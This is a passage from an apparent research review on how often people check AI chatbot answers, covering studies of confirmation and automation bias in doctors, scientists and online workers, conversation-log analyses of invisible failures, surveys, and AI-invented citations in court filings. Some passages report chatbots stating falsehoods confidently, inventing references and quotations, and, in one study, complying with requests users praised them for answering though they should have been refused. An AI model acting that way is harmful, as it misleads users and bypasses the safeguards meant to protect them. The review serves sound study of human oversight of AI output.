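People may also stop checking because it is no longer worth their time. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. If 20% of answers are wrong, a user has to check five answers on average to find one error, which takes 15 minutes. If 2% are wrong, it takes 50 checks and 150 minutes. In general, the average time to find an error is t/p, where t is the time per check and p is the share of answers that are wrong, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes each error take ten times as long to find.

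By the same ratio, at a 2% error rate, a user should spend three minutes checking an answer only if acting on a false one would do more harm than losing two and a half hours. That makes a drug dose well worth checking, but not the name of an actor in an old film. Leaving the actor's name unchecked is reasonable, so not every unchecked answer should be called "overreliance."

Real checks also miss some errors and reject some right answers. Let s be the share of errors that a check reveals, and f the share of right answers that the checker wrongly rejects. If missing an error and rejecting a right answer do equal harm, even an effortless check helps only when p × s is greater than (1 − p) × f. Suppose a user catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of right answers. At a 20% error rate, the user would correct 16 wrong answers and spoil 1.6 right ones in every 100 checks. At a 2% error rate,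 the user would correct 1.6 and spoil almost 2, and so would do slightly better by accepting everything.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard two-choice questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and knew that it was usually but not always right. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question, and their accuracy rose from 55% before talking to the model to 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by accepting those earlier answers.

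The case for not checking is strongest when the stakes are low and the user has no better source of knowledge than the assistant. It is weaker when the user doesn't know how likely the answer is to be wrong, which is nearly always. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time on average may be wrong far more often about, say, the rules of a small town's planning office. The person who skips the check may also not be the one harmed by the mistake. A consultant who pastes a false figure into a client's report without checking it saves three minutes and passes the risk to the client. The developer also gets no complaint to learn from.

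In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person, whereas weighing costs in this way would make it depend on the question. In their experiment, 199 people saw a chatbot's answers to six factual questions, such as the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could look up anything they wanted, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked regardless of the question, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Prior attitudes, including trust in chatbots, predicted checking better than the properties of the answers did.

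A fixed habit can be sensible because deciding which answers to check also takes effort. But half of these answers were wrong, so someone spending three minutes on each check would have found an error every six minutes on average. That is too little time per error to explain why some people never checked. They may not have cared much about the answers, since they were paid ten pence per question answered.

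### Looking for confirmation

Checking an answer helps little if people mainly notice evidence that supports it. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues tested for this bias in 106 freelancers who had plenty of time and decent pay. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks at $17.50 a question. For each question, they first estimated the probability that each of two answers was correct. They then read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and estimated the probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI and gave a third estimate.

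Recchia and colleagues found that this research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. A later group, who earned an extra $15 for most questions they got right, showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. This mistake is easy to make because a wrong answer may contain only one false step, so a user can confirm four of its five facts and still miss the error.

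The result fits confirmation bias but does not prove it, because no randomly chosen group did the same research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. The web pages themselves may have misled people on these questions. Yazan and colleagues cite independent evidence that this can happen, from five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news story as true. The freelancers' research still had some value, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

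It did not, however, make them more accurate than GPT-4. Their final accuracy was about 74%, or 73% in a group that also had a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, scored 73%. Two of those ten got 90% and 88% right, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this may just reflect who happened to be in it. But the two scores do show that someone with enough skill and a browser could answer most of the questions.

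In the earlier GPT-3.5 study, the team also tried a direct remedy for one-sided thinking. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before starting their conversation. They moved less towards the model's original answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

The way people caught GPT-3.5's errors may not work with later models. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone ended up right even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the truth from its replies to different questions, or did both. Models that contradict themselves less give users fewer chances to catch errors this way, even if they are just as wrong on the questions they fail.

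### The effort of correcting a machine

Someone who finds an error may also have to correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra step changes how many errors people flag. They had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. On each of ten screens, workers saw a table and a figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, modelling the mistakes on those that language models make in this task. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

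Workers who had to supply the right figure flagged fewer errors, as the researchers had predicted. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. The extra work made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the figure was wrong. A developer who counts complaints would therefore see fewer of them, even though accuracy did not suffer.

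The experiment cannot show whether these workers looked less closely and caught fewer of the errors, or caught as many but reported fewer to avoid the typing. Users of assistants also have to choose whether to report an error they notice. A thumbs-down takes one click, but explaining what was wrong takes at least a sentence.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether early experience with the AI affected later checking. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven, which counts against the idea that a few good answers make people careless. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, an adviser's record made people more likely to accept its next error only if they had seen the true answers, and Beck's workers got no such feedback. Three screens also can't represent months of daily use,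 and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too short to show effects that build up over time.

A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers had no useful effect either. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or the workers may already have been doing their best, and money cannot help someone who doesn't understand the table. Shaw and Nave had more success with payments for each right answer, combined with immediate feedback.

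Attitudes to AI did predict performance. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey about those attitudes a week earlier, and those who viewed AI and automation more favourably missed more of the errors and were less accurate overall. More sceptical workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This correlation does not show that making people more sceptical would improve their checking, but it agrees with what Yazan and colleagues found about trust in chatbots. It also suggests that a developer who asks AI enthusiasts to review its model's answers will hear about fewer of the mistakes.

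### Wording and presentation as signs of truth

The workers in Beck's study caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. They also spent about as long on correct figures (55 seconds) as on wrong ones (54 seconds), so the errors do not seem to have slowed them down.

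Language assistants rarely make spelling mistakes or leave sentences unfinished. In human writing, such slips can warn readers of a careless author, and their absence can make a text seem more reliable than it is. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of evaluators judging answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written, well organised and had plausible citations. They also frequently confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, which suggests that a general impression of quality had influenced their judgement of facts.

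That study cannot show that fluent writing caused the mistakes, because Oliveira and colleagues changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, and evaluators may also have grown tired. A proper test would give different people the same false claim in different wording.

Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned people to a warm or a neutral chatbot. People agreed with wrong answers more often when they came from the warm one, although a friendly tone is no evidence that an answer is true. But a chatbot can be warm without sounding confident, so this result does not show how much confident wording matters.

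The conversational format may have an effect of its own. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Anderl and colleagues (2024), who found that people judged information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia page, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in it. In the third experiment of Jones and colleagues, people accepted a false answer more often after a conversation than after a one-line message. Both sounded certain, so certainty alone cannot explain the difference. However, the conversations also gave reasons, and it is sensible to find reasons persuasive, even when they turn out to be false.

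Telling people that an answer is uncertain does not necessarily make them check it. Kim and colleagues (2024; also described by Yazan and colleagues) studied how an AI's expressions of uncertainty affected people answering medical questions. Participants could search the web, and searching reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy. But people with access to the AI were less accurate overall than people without it, and they checked other sources less.

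## Comparisons of experts and novices

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or paid volunteers who knew little about the questions. People who know more about the subject or about chatbots should catch more errors. A doctor who has never used a chatbot may recognise a wrong dose at once. A student who uses one every day may know nothing about doses, yet know that chatbots invent references and that a follow-up question often exposes a mistake. Researchers have mostly studied knowledge of the subject, and mostly in doctors.

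### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center each chose three of their own papers, which few others would know as well, and wrote twelve questions about them. A system running on Mixtral, an older open model, answered the questions from the text of the papers. In two-hour sessions, the experts first read the answers and said aloud what was wrong with them. They then reviewed the answers again using a list of 34 questions about particular kinds of error.

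On the first reading, the experts were good at judging content. All ten pointed out places where the system got a paper wrong, and eight noted answers that missed the paper's main point. One had asked what a diffractive optic is and read that it works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The expert objected that it works by diffraction, as the name suggests. A reader who didn't know physics might well have accepted the answer, because all four processes do happen to light.

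The experts did much worse on references. Only one of the ten noted an invented citation on the first reading. Eight did so with the list, according to the paper's table, though its text names only five. One expert noticed a faulty reference because it had the expert's own name wrong. Even a reader who knows the physics has to look up a page number or journal title to tell whether it is real. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts did not know that models often invent citations, and that a timed session was too short to check them. Lawyers have filed invented citations in court, although checking citations is part of their job.

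The researchers counted experts rather than errors, so the study gives no catch rate. The experts also read everything twice, and the second reading alone may have helped. But on the first reading only one expert noted invented terms and only one noted invented numbers, and the second reading produced no further reports of either. This suggests that the list mattered more for citations than the second reading did, unless few invented terms or numbers were left to find.

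In an earlier round, two experts and a language-model developer labelled the problems in 68 answers. They produced 49 different labels, of which 20 came from both the developer and the experts, 14 only from the developer and 15 only from the experts. One answer described the testing of a microphone array but left out the main test. An expert saw that this distorted the order of events, whereas the developer noted only that the answer lacked detail. With only three people labelling, the counts are weak evidence, but the example shows how someone who understands the system well can notice a problem without seeing why it matters.

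### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

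The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for physicians given flawed recommendations and 90.5% for the others.

These averages understate the harm done by each error, because both groups had sound advice on the other three cases. If the errors did no harm on those three, the loss on the three affected cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap is help that the first group missed. The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether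 the 20 hours of training helped.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planted ones. In the study, 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years in medicine, diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of answer: a single diagnosis, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses.

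When the AI gave a single wrong diagnosis, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. They did so 30% of the time when the AI showed step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% of the time when it listed five diagnoses with a wrong one at the top. The list had the worst result even though it was the most familiar format, since doctors normally compare several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and so discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

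The difference between formats may be smaller than it looks. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones, so its errors in the list format may have been on harder cases. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without AI.

Sources can mislead experts too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an assistant's answer with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the assistant's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

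In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). Physicians kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the wrong answer in the passages, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one passage supported it. They gave up these correct answers even though they had to read the cited text, with the relevant sentences highlighted. A passage about the right disease and the right drug can look like support for a claim it does not establish.

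The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages looked convincing. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the assistant's answer, so some may already have changed their minds and then judged the evidence more favorably.

### How much experience protects

The strongest evidence that experience helps comes from an experiment with a simulated AI rather than a language model. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81% to 25% for the moderately experienced and from 82% to 46%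 for the very experienced. Experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong, though even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of those mammograms.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared laypeople, medical students and doctors. The 623 laypeople had to tell melanoma from harmless moles with help from an image-recognition AI that was wrong on two of every twelve pictures. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation, written for one group by the language model GPT-4V. Wrong predictions lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6 points when shown without an explanation and by 21.1 points when the language model explained them.

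The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that an expert can evaluate an explanation against "an existing body of knowledge", while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the physicians' result supports it only weakly. Without AI, they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much.

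The 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, so comparing the two groups removes the difference in difficulty. More of the students were right only on pictures where the AI was also right, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of deference. However, a student who ignored the AI but did not know the harder diseases could show the same pattern, so the measure mixes how much people knew with how readily they followed advice.

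Among physicians who saw language-model explanations, the share who fitted this deferential pattern was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. This figure is rough because the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each. It matters because chatbot users normally ask first and form an opinion afterwards, whereas Chanda's physicians had all committed to an answer before the assistant could influence them.

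Doctors can also lack expertise in particular areas of medicine. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested 28 physicians at one Chinese hospital, from doctors just past their residency to consultants in blood diseases, on five rare cases each. Suggestions from OpenAI's o1 made the less experienced physicians more accurate but did not significantly help the specialists. When the model missed the right diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve or got worse.

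The people who gain most from advice may thus have trouble telling when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern among laypeople. Those who were right only when the AI was right had scored 65.8% on their own, compared with 72.5% for the others.

Experience did not clearly matter in every study. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step answers helped radiologists with less than twelve years in the field about as much as those with more, and generalists about as much as specialists. But they compared overall accuracy, so they could have missed a difference in how often these groups followed wrong advice.

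Time pressure can explain only part of experts' lapses. Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit and still repeated at least a quarter of the model's wrong diagnoses. Haste may have contributed to the lapses of the physicians in Pakistan, who had about twelve minutes per case, and of the NASA scientists, who had to get through a long list in one sitting. However, none of the researchers tested this by giving some experts more time than others.

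Programmers have an advantage over doctors because they can run a piece of code to see whether it works, but early evidence suggested that they still missed many errors. Kabir and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined an early ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Twelve programmers who read a selection of the answers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Assistants now write far better code, so the 52% figure is out of date. The 39% figure may be less so, because much of an answer about programming is explanation, which can be false even when the code runs.

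### Skill in working with AI

Knowing how to use an assistant may help people catch errors even on unfamiliar subjects. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines this skill in about 27,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. They come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who used ChatGPT for free and agreed to share them. A language model graded the user's fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high, based on behaviour such as refining a request or questioning an answer. Other language models judged whether the assistant had failed.

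The main results cover 20,969 conversations, after the researchers excluded two unusual groups. One consisted of variations on a viral 2023 prompt for writing image descriptions, and the other apparently came from a bot in a game's chat.

The models detected at least one failure in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent users. But only 22% of the failures in the most fluent users' conversations were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem, compared with 86% for the least fluent.

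Potts and Sudhof also report the share of failures that were visible, which was 59% for the most fluent and 12% for the least fluent. The two measures do not add up to 100% because the models could also label a failure "mixed", which presumably accounts for the rest. Multiplying the shares by the failure rates gives the approximate number of each kind per 100 conversations:

| Per 100 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
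|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 24 | 64 |
| Invisible | 21 | 14 |
| Mixed | Under 1 | 12 |
| Visible | 3 | 38 |

The most fluent users therefore had fewer invisible failures in total, and a smaller share of their failures was invisible. A developer who counted only visible failures would find about 13 times as many among the most fluent users, although their overall failure rate was less than three times as high.

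More visible failures can mean better checking. Suppose two people each receive the same ten wrong answers, and one objects to six of them while the other objects to one. The first person's conversations look much worse, but that person ends up with fewer false beliefs. The count of silent failures is also less reliable, because a model judging a conversation has less evidence of an error when the user does not object. The true failure rate among the least fluent users may therefore be higher than 24%.

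The other reason for the difference is that more fluent users attempt harder tasks. On a five-point scale of complexity, the most fluent users' tasks averaged 3.1, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. Regardless of skill, someone who asks for a working database will see more failures than someone who asks for a birthday greeting.

Potts and Sudhof used a statistical model to try to separate these effects, also adjusting for the length and topic of each conversation. By their estimates, each step up in fluency raised the odds of a conversation without failure by about 12% and doubled the odds that a failure was visible. More complex tasks made failures less visible, so task difficulty cannot explain why fluent users' failures were visible more often. The 12% figure is less reliable because failures often make conversations longer, so adjusting for length may remove some of the variation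 in failure that the model is meant to explain.

A more serious problem is that the measures of fluency and visibility overlap. The first model counted pushing back as evidence of fluency and passive acceptance as evidence against it, but pushing back also makes a failure visible. The finding that fluent users' failures are more visible therefore follows partly from the definitions.

The researchers also did not measure what users knew about the subject. A nurse who corrects a chatbot's statement about a drug may look fluent with AI when the correction comes from nursing knowledge. Testing whether skill with AI by itself helps people catch errors would require measuring that skill beforehand and giving the same wrong answers to people with equal knowledge of the subject.

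### Whose complaints reach the developer

If people with the relevant knowledge catch more errors, they will send more than their share of the complaints, unless they are much less willing to report what they find. Complaints will also be spread unevenly across subjects. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers about programming, mostly to programmers, and 1,000 about tenancy law, mostly to tenants. If programmers catch 60% of the errors, tenants catch 15%, and both report a tenth of what they catch, the developer receives 60 complaints about code and 15 about law. Judged by complaints, the assistant would appear four times as reliable on law, where relying on it is riskier because users miss more of its errors.

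Complaints can also overrepresent some kinds of error within a single subject. If the NASA scientists had sent feedback after their first reading, they would have reported many misread arguments and hardly any invented references. A developer could easily mistake such detailed expert criticism for a full account of what was wrong.

Experts' objections can also be wrong. Medical Economics notes that people often override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do so most. In Chanda's study, either the physician or the assistant, but not both, was right at first in 219 cases. The physicians correctly rejected the assistant's wrong answer in 31 of these cases and failed to adopt its right answer in 61. If they had pressed thumbs-down in all 92, about two-thirds of the complaints would have been about correct answers.

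That proportion depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. In these cases, the assistant was right 171 times out of 219. The proportion will probably rise as assistants improve, just as checking turns more right answers into wrong ones when errors are rare, so a developer will have to check the complaints as well as the answers.

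## Evidence from real use: conversation logs, surveys and court records

Researchers studying everyday use don't have a set of known correct answers, as they do in experiments, so they study what people type after a bad answer and what they say about their own habits. Court records provide rarer evidence of false statements that the filer missed and that then reached a reader with a reason to check them.

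### Failures in 100,000 conversations

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that they also used to study fluency. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They left out immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit conversations, then sampled at random from the rest.

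They found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. Of those failures, 79% were invisible. In another 12%, the user reacted, for example by correcting the assistant or repeating the request. The remaining 9% were mixed, because the user objected to one problem but not another. A developer who looked only for complaints and corrections would have found about one failure in five, even counting the mixed ones.

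Language models did the labelling in two stages. First, three models checked each conversation turn by turn for 63 signals. Fifty concerned the assistant, such as whether it contradicted itself, and 13 concerned the user, such as whether they expressed frustration. Then a model received a short report of these signals, without the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and of what kind. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether there had been a failure 94% of the time when they worked from these reports, compared with 86% when they worked from the conversations alone.

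The higher agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since two judges who read the same summary will tend to be misled by the same mistakes in it. The models agreed less about the signals themselves. They gave the same verdict on whether an answer contained a factual error 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49.

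Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns, and one conversation could show several. The pattern closest to a missed error is "the confidence trap", in which the assistant states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. It was one of the three most common patterns, each of which appeared in more than 7,600 conversations and outnumbered the visible failures. The other two were "the walkaway", in which the user leaves with the problem unsolved, and "the silent mismatch", in which the assistant gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask.

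The 63% is not an error rate, because a walkaway or a mismatch can happen without the AI saying anything false. The list of problem signals even includes giving the user more than they asked for and answering without asking for clarification.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used a narrower definition and human judges. They selected 400 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, each with two questions and two answers from the spring or summer of 2023. They left out stories and code, which are hard to judge objectively. The judges found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers. Of these, 94 ignored part of the request or contradicted something said earlier, and the other 157, about 20% of all answers, contradicted known facts.

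Even this figure is approximate, because three judges who read the same 200 conversations agreed only moderately about which answers contained hallucinations. It is still a better guide than the 63% figure to how often chatbots of that period gave false answers. Ren and colleagues did not record whether users noticed the hallucinations.

### What a user's silence can mean

When a user says nothing after a false answer, the conversation log looks the same whether they missed the error or noticed it and left.

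In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so could not have objected to the answer there. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%.

Their percentages suggest that most of the invisible failures come from single-message conversations, in which the user never wrote again, although they conclude otherwise. If every failure in these conversations was invisible, the sample contained about 36,000 such failures, and the longer conversations contained about 26,000 failures, half of them invisible. Single-message conversations would then account for almost three-quarters of the invisible failures.

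The 50% is therefore the better measure of how people behave when they have a chance to object. It is also biased, since people often keep writing because something went wrong. The 79% still matters to a developer who relies on what users write, because a user who leaves without replying supplies no correction, whatever the reason.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and tend to know the subject. Potts and Sudhof suggest that developers should perhaps worry more about subjects with few visible failures.

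To see whether the results held for newer models, the researchers took 2,000 single-message conversations and had four models answer the same prompts: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and older GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to less than 10% for the new ones, but the vast majority of failures were still invisible.

The finding about invisibility follows almost automatically from the design, because the original users never saw the new answers and so could not have objected to them. The lower failure rate is more informative, but it may be an underestimate. Potts and Sudhof argue that their labelling was reliable for WildChat because the labelling models were far more capable than the models they judged. Opus 4.6 has no such advantage when it labels its own answers, and it may miss the same kinds of errors that it makes.

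The 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the main results. If single-message conversations contained about 36,000 failures, their failure rate was about 57%. The difference suggests the overall rates depend a good deal on the sample or details of the labelling.

### What people write when they reply

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 conversations from WildChat and 74 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and marked each user message after the first that contained feedback on the previous answer. The second user message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of the 74 LMSYS conversations. From the fifth user message onwards, nearly every one in both sets contained feedback, and it was rarely positive.

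These shares don't necessarily contradict a finding that users say nothing about most failures, because the two studies cover different people. Liu and colleagues counted feedback only in conversations that continued, and users often continue because the answer was not what they wanted. Someone who believes a false answer has less reason to write again. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier study that selected messages containing feedback, so they probably contain more of it than usual.

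"Feedback" here covers rephrasing a request, asking for something the answer left out, and telling the assistant it was wrong, with or without a correction. A user who asks for labels on a chart's axis has therefore given feedback, but the developer can't learn from it whether the chart's numbers were right.

Praise is also a poor sign of accuracy. In both collections, the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising an assistant for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, however, these prompts were also of higher quality on average, so some users were probably pleased with a good answer to a hard question.

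A developer with millions of conversations has to find user feedback automatically. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on whole conversations, and it detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback. More recent models would probably do better, but the result shows how a developer can overlook an error even after the user has pointed it out in writing.

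### When Claude produces a document or a program

Users may question polished work less than ordinary chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026. A Claude model recorded whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours, such as checking facts or specifying a format. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

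Users who received an artifact gave more direction. For instance, the share who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher than in other conversations. But they were less likely to check facts (3.7 points lower), question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points lower) or point out missing context (5.2 points lower).

These figures are differences between rates, though some press reports have misread them as the rates themselves. A gap of 3.7 points does not mean that 3.7% of users check facts. Its importance depends on how many users check facts in ordinary conversations. A fall from 10% to 6.3% would be a drop of more than a third, while a fall from 40% to 36.3% would be minor.

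One possible explanation is that people assume work is finished because it looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as the design of a web page, and that people may check artifacts outside the conversation. They can run a program, for example, or show a report to a colleague. The conversation would not include these checks, so the figures cannot establish that these users were less careful.

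Anthropic found a much larger difference between users who built on Claude's earlier replies and those who accepted the first response and moved on. The first group was 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. But longer conversations give people more chances to question something, so the ratio does not show that refining an answer makes people more critical.

### What people say about checking

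Surveys can cover checks that happen outside the chat. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite two large ones. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. In a survey by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users said they regularly checked AI-generated content.

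Such survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. A nurse who looks up every dose an assistant gives but never checks a recipe could truthfully say both that she regularly checks AI answers and that she relies on them without checking. Neither figure measures how often people check the AI answers that matter most to them.

Interviews give some idea of what people mean by checking. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes Northwestern University researchers' interviews with 20 people who used AI for news. The interviewees knew the answers were imperfect. Many looked at the citations for outlets such as CNN or The New York Times, often without clicking the links, and some said they could trust the answer because they trusted CNN. These people could honestly tell a survey that they look at the sources, but a glance at the outlet's name would not have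 exposed the invented quotation that Gemini attributed to Radio France. However, the interviewees said they still went to established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories.

Ryser and colleagues also ran an online survey, mostly of people in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 participants who used language models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so these figures may not hold for users in general.

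One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Anyone in the 18% could reasonably have said the same. Nobody can report an error they missed, so the question measures how many people have recognised a hallucination rather than how many have read one.

For the same reason, we can infer very little about the catch rate from the 68%. Suppose everyone has read n false answers and has the same chance c of catching each one. The share who have caught at least one is then 1 − (1 − c)^n. If each person has read two false answers, a share of 68% implies a catch rate of about 43%. With five false answers each, the implied rate is about 20%, and with twenty it is less than 6%. As people use assistants for longer, more of them will say they have caught an error, even if their catch rate never improves.

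Of the survey respondents who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them by poor content, such as answers that were inconsistent or plainly wrong. These signs are missing when an otherwise excellent answer contains a false date.

Some participants became suspicious only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that they now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. By then it was too late to rate or correct most of those answers, and the person still did not know which were false.

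### Invented citations in court

A court filing gets much closer scrutiny than most AI-assisted writing. The other side has a reason to attack it, a judge has to rule on it, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material invented by AI.

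That count comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. In late December 2025 the database contained only 712 decisions, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

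An entry normally means that a court found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material, though Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. An entry does not necessarily mean that anyone was punished. Vaquill counted professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers.

In most of these cases, the person who filed the document presumably believed the citations were real or never checked them. One exception was a Colorado lawyer who discovered before a hearing that his filing contained fake cases, but did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern.

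The database has no column for who noticed the fake material or how long that took, so the evidence on both comes from individual cases:

| Case | Who let the fake material through | Who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ayinde (England) | The claimant's barrister and solicitor | The defendant's solicitors |
| Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue (New York) | The defendant's lawyer | The opposing lawyers |
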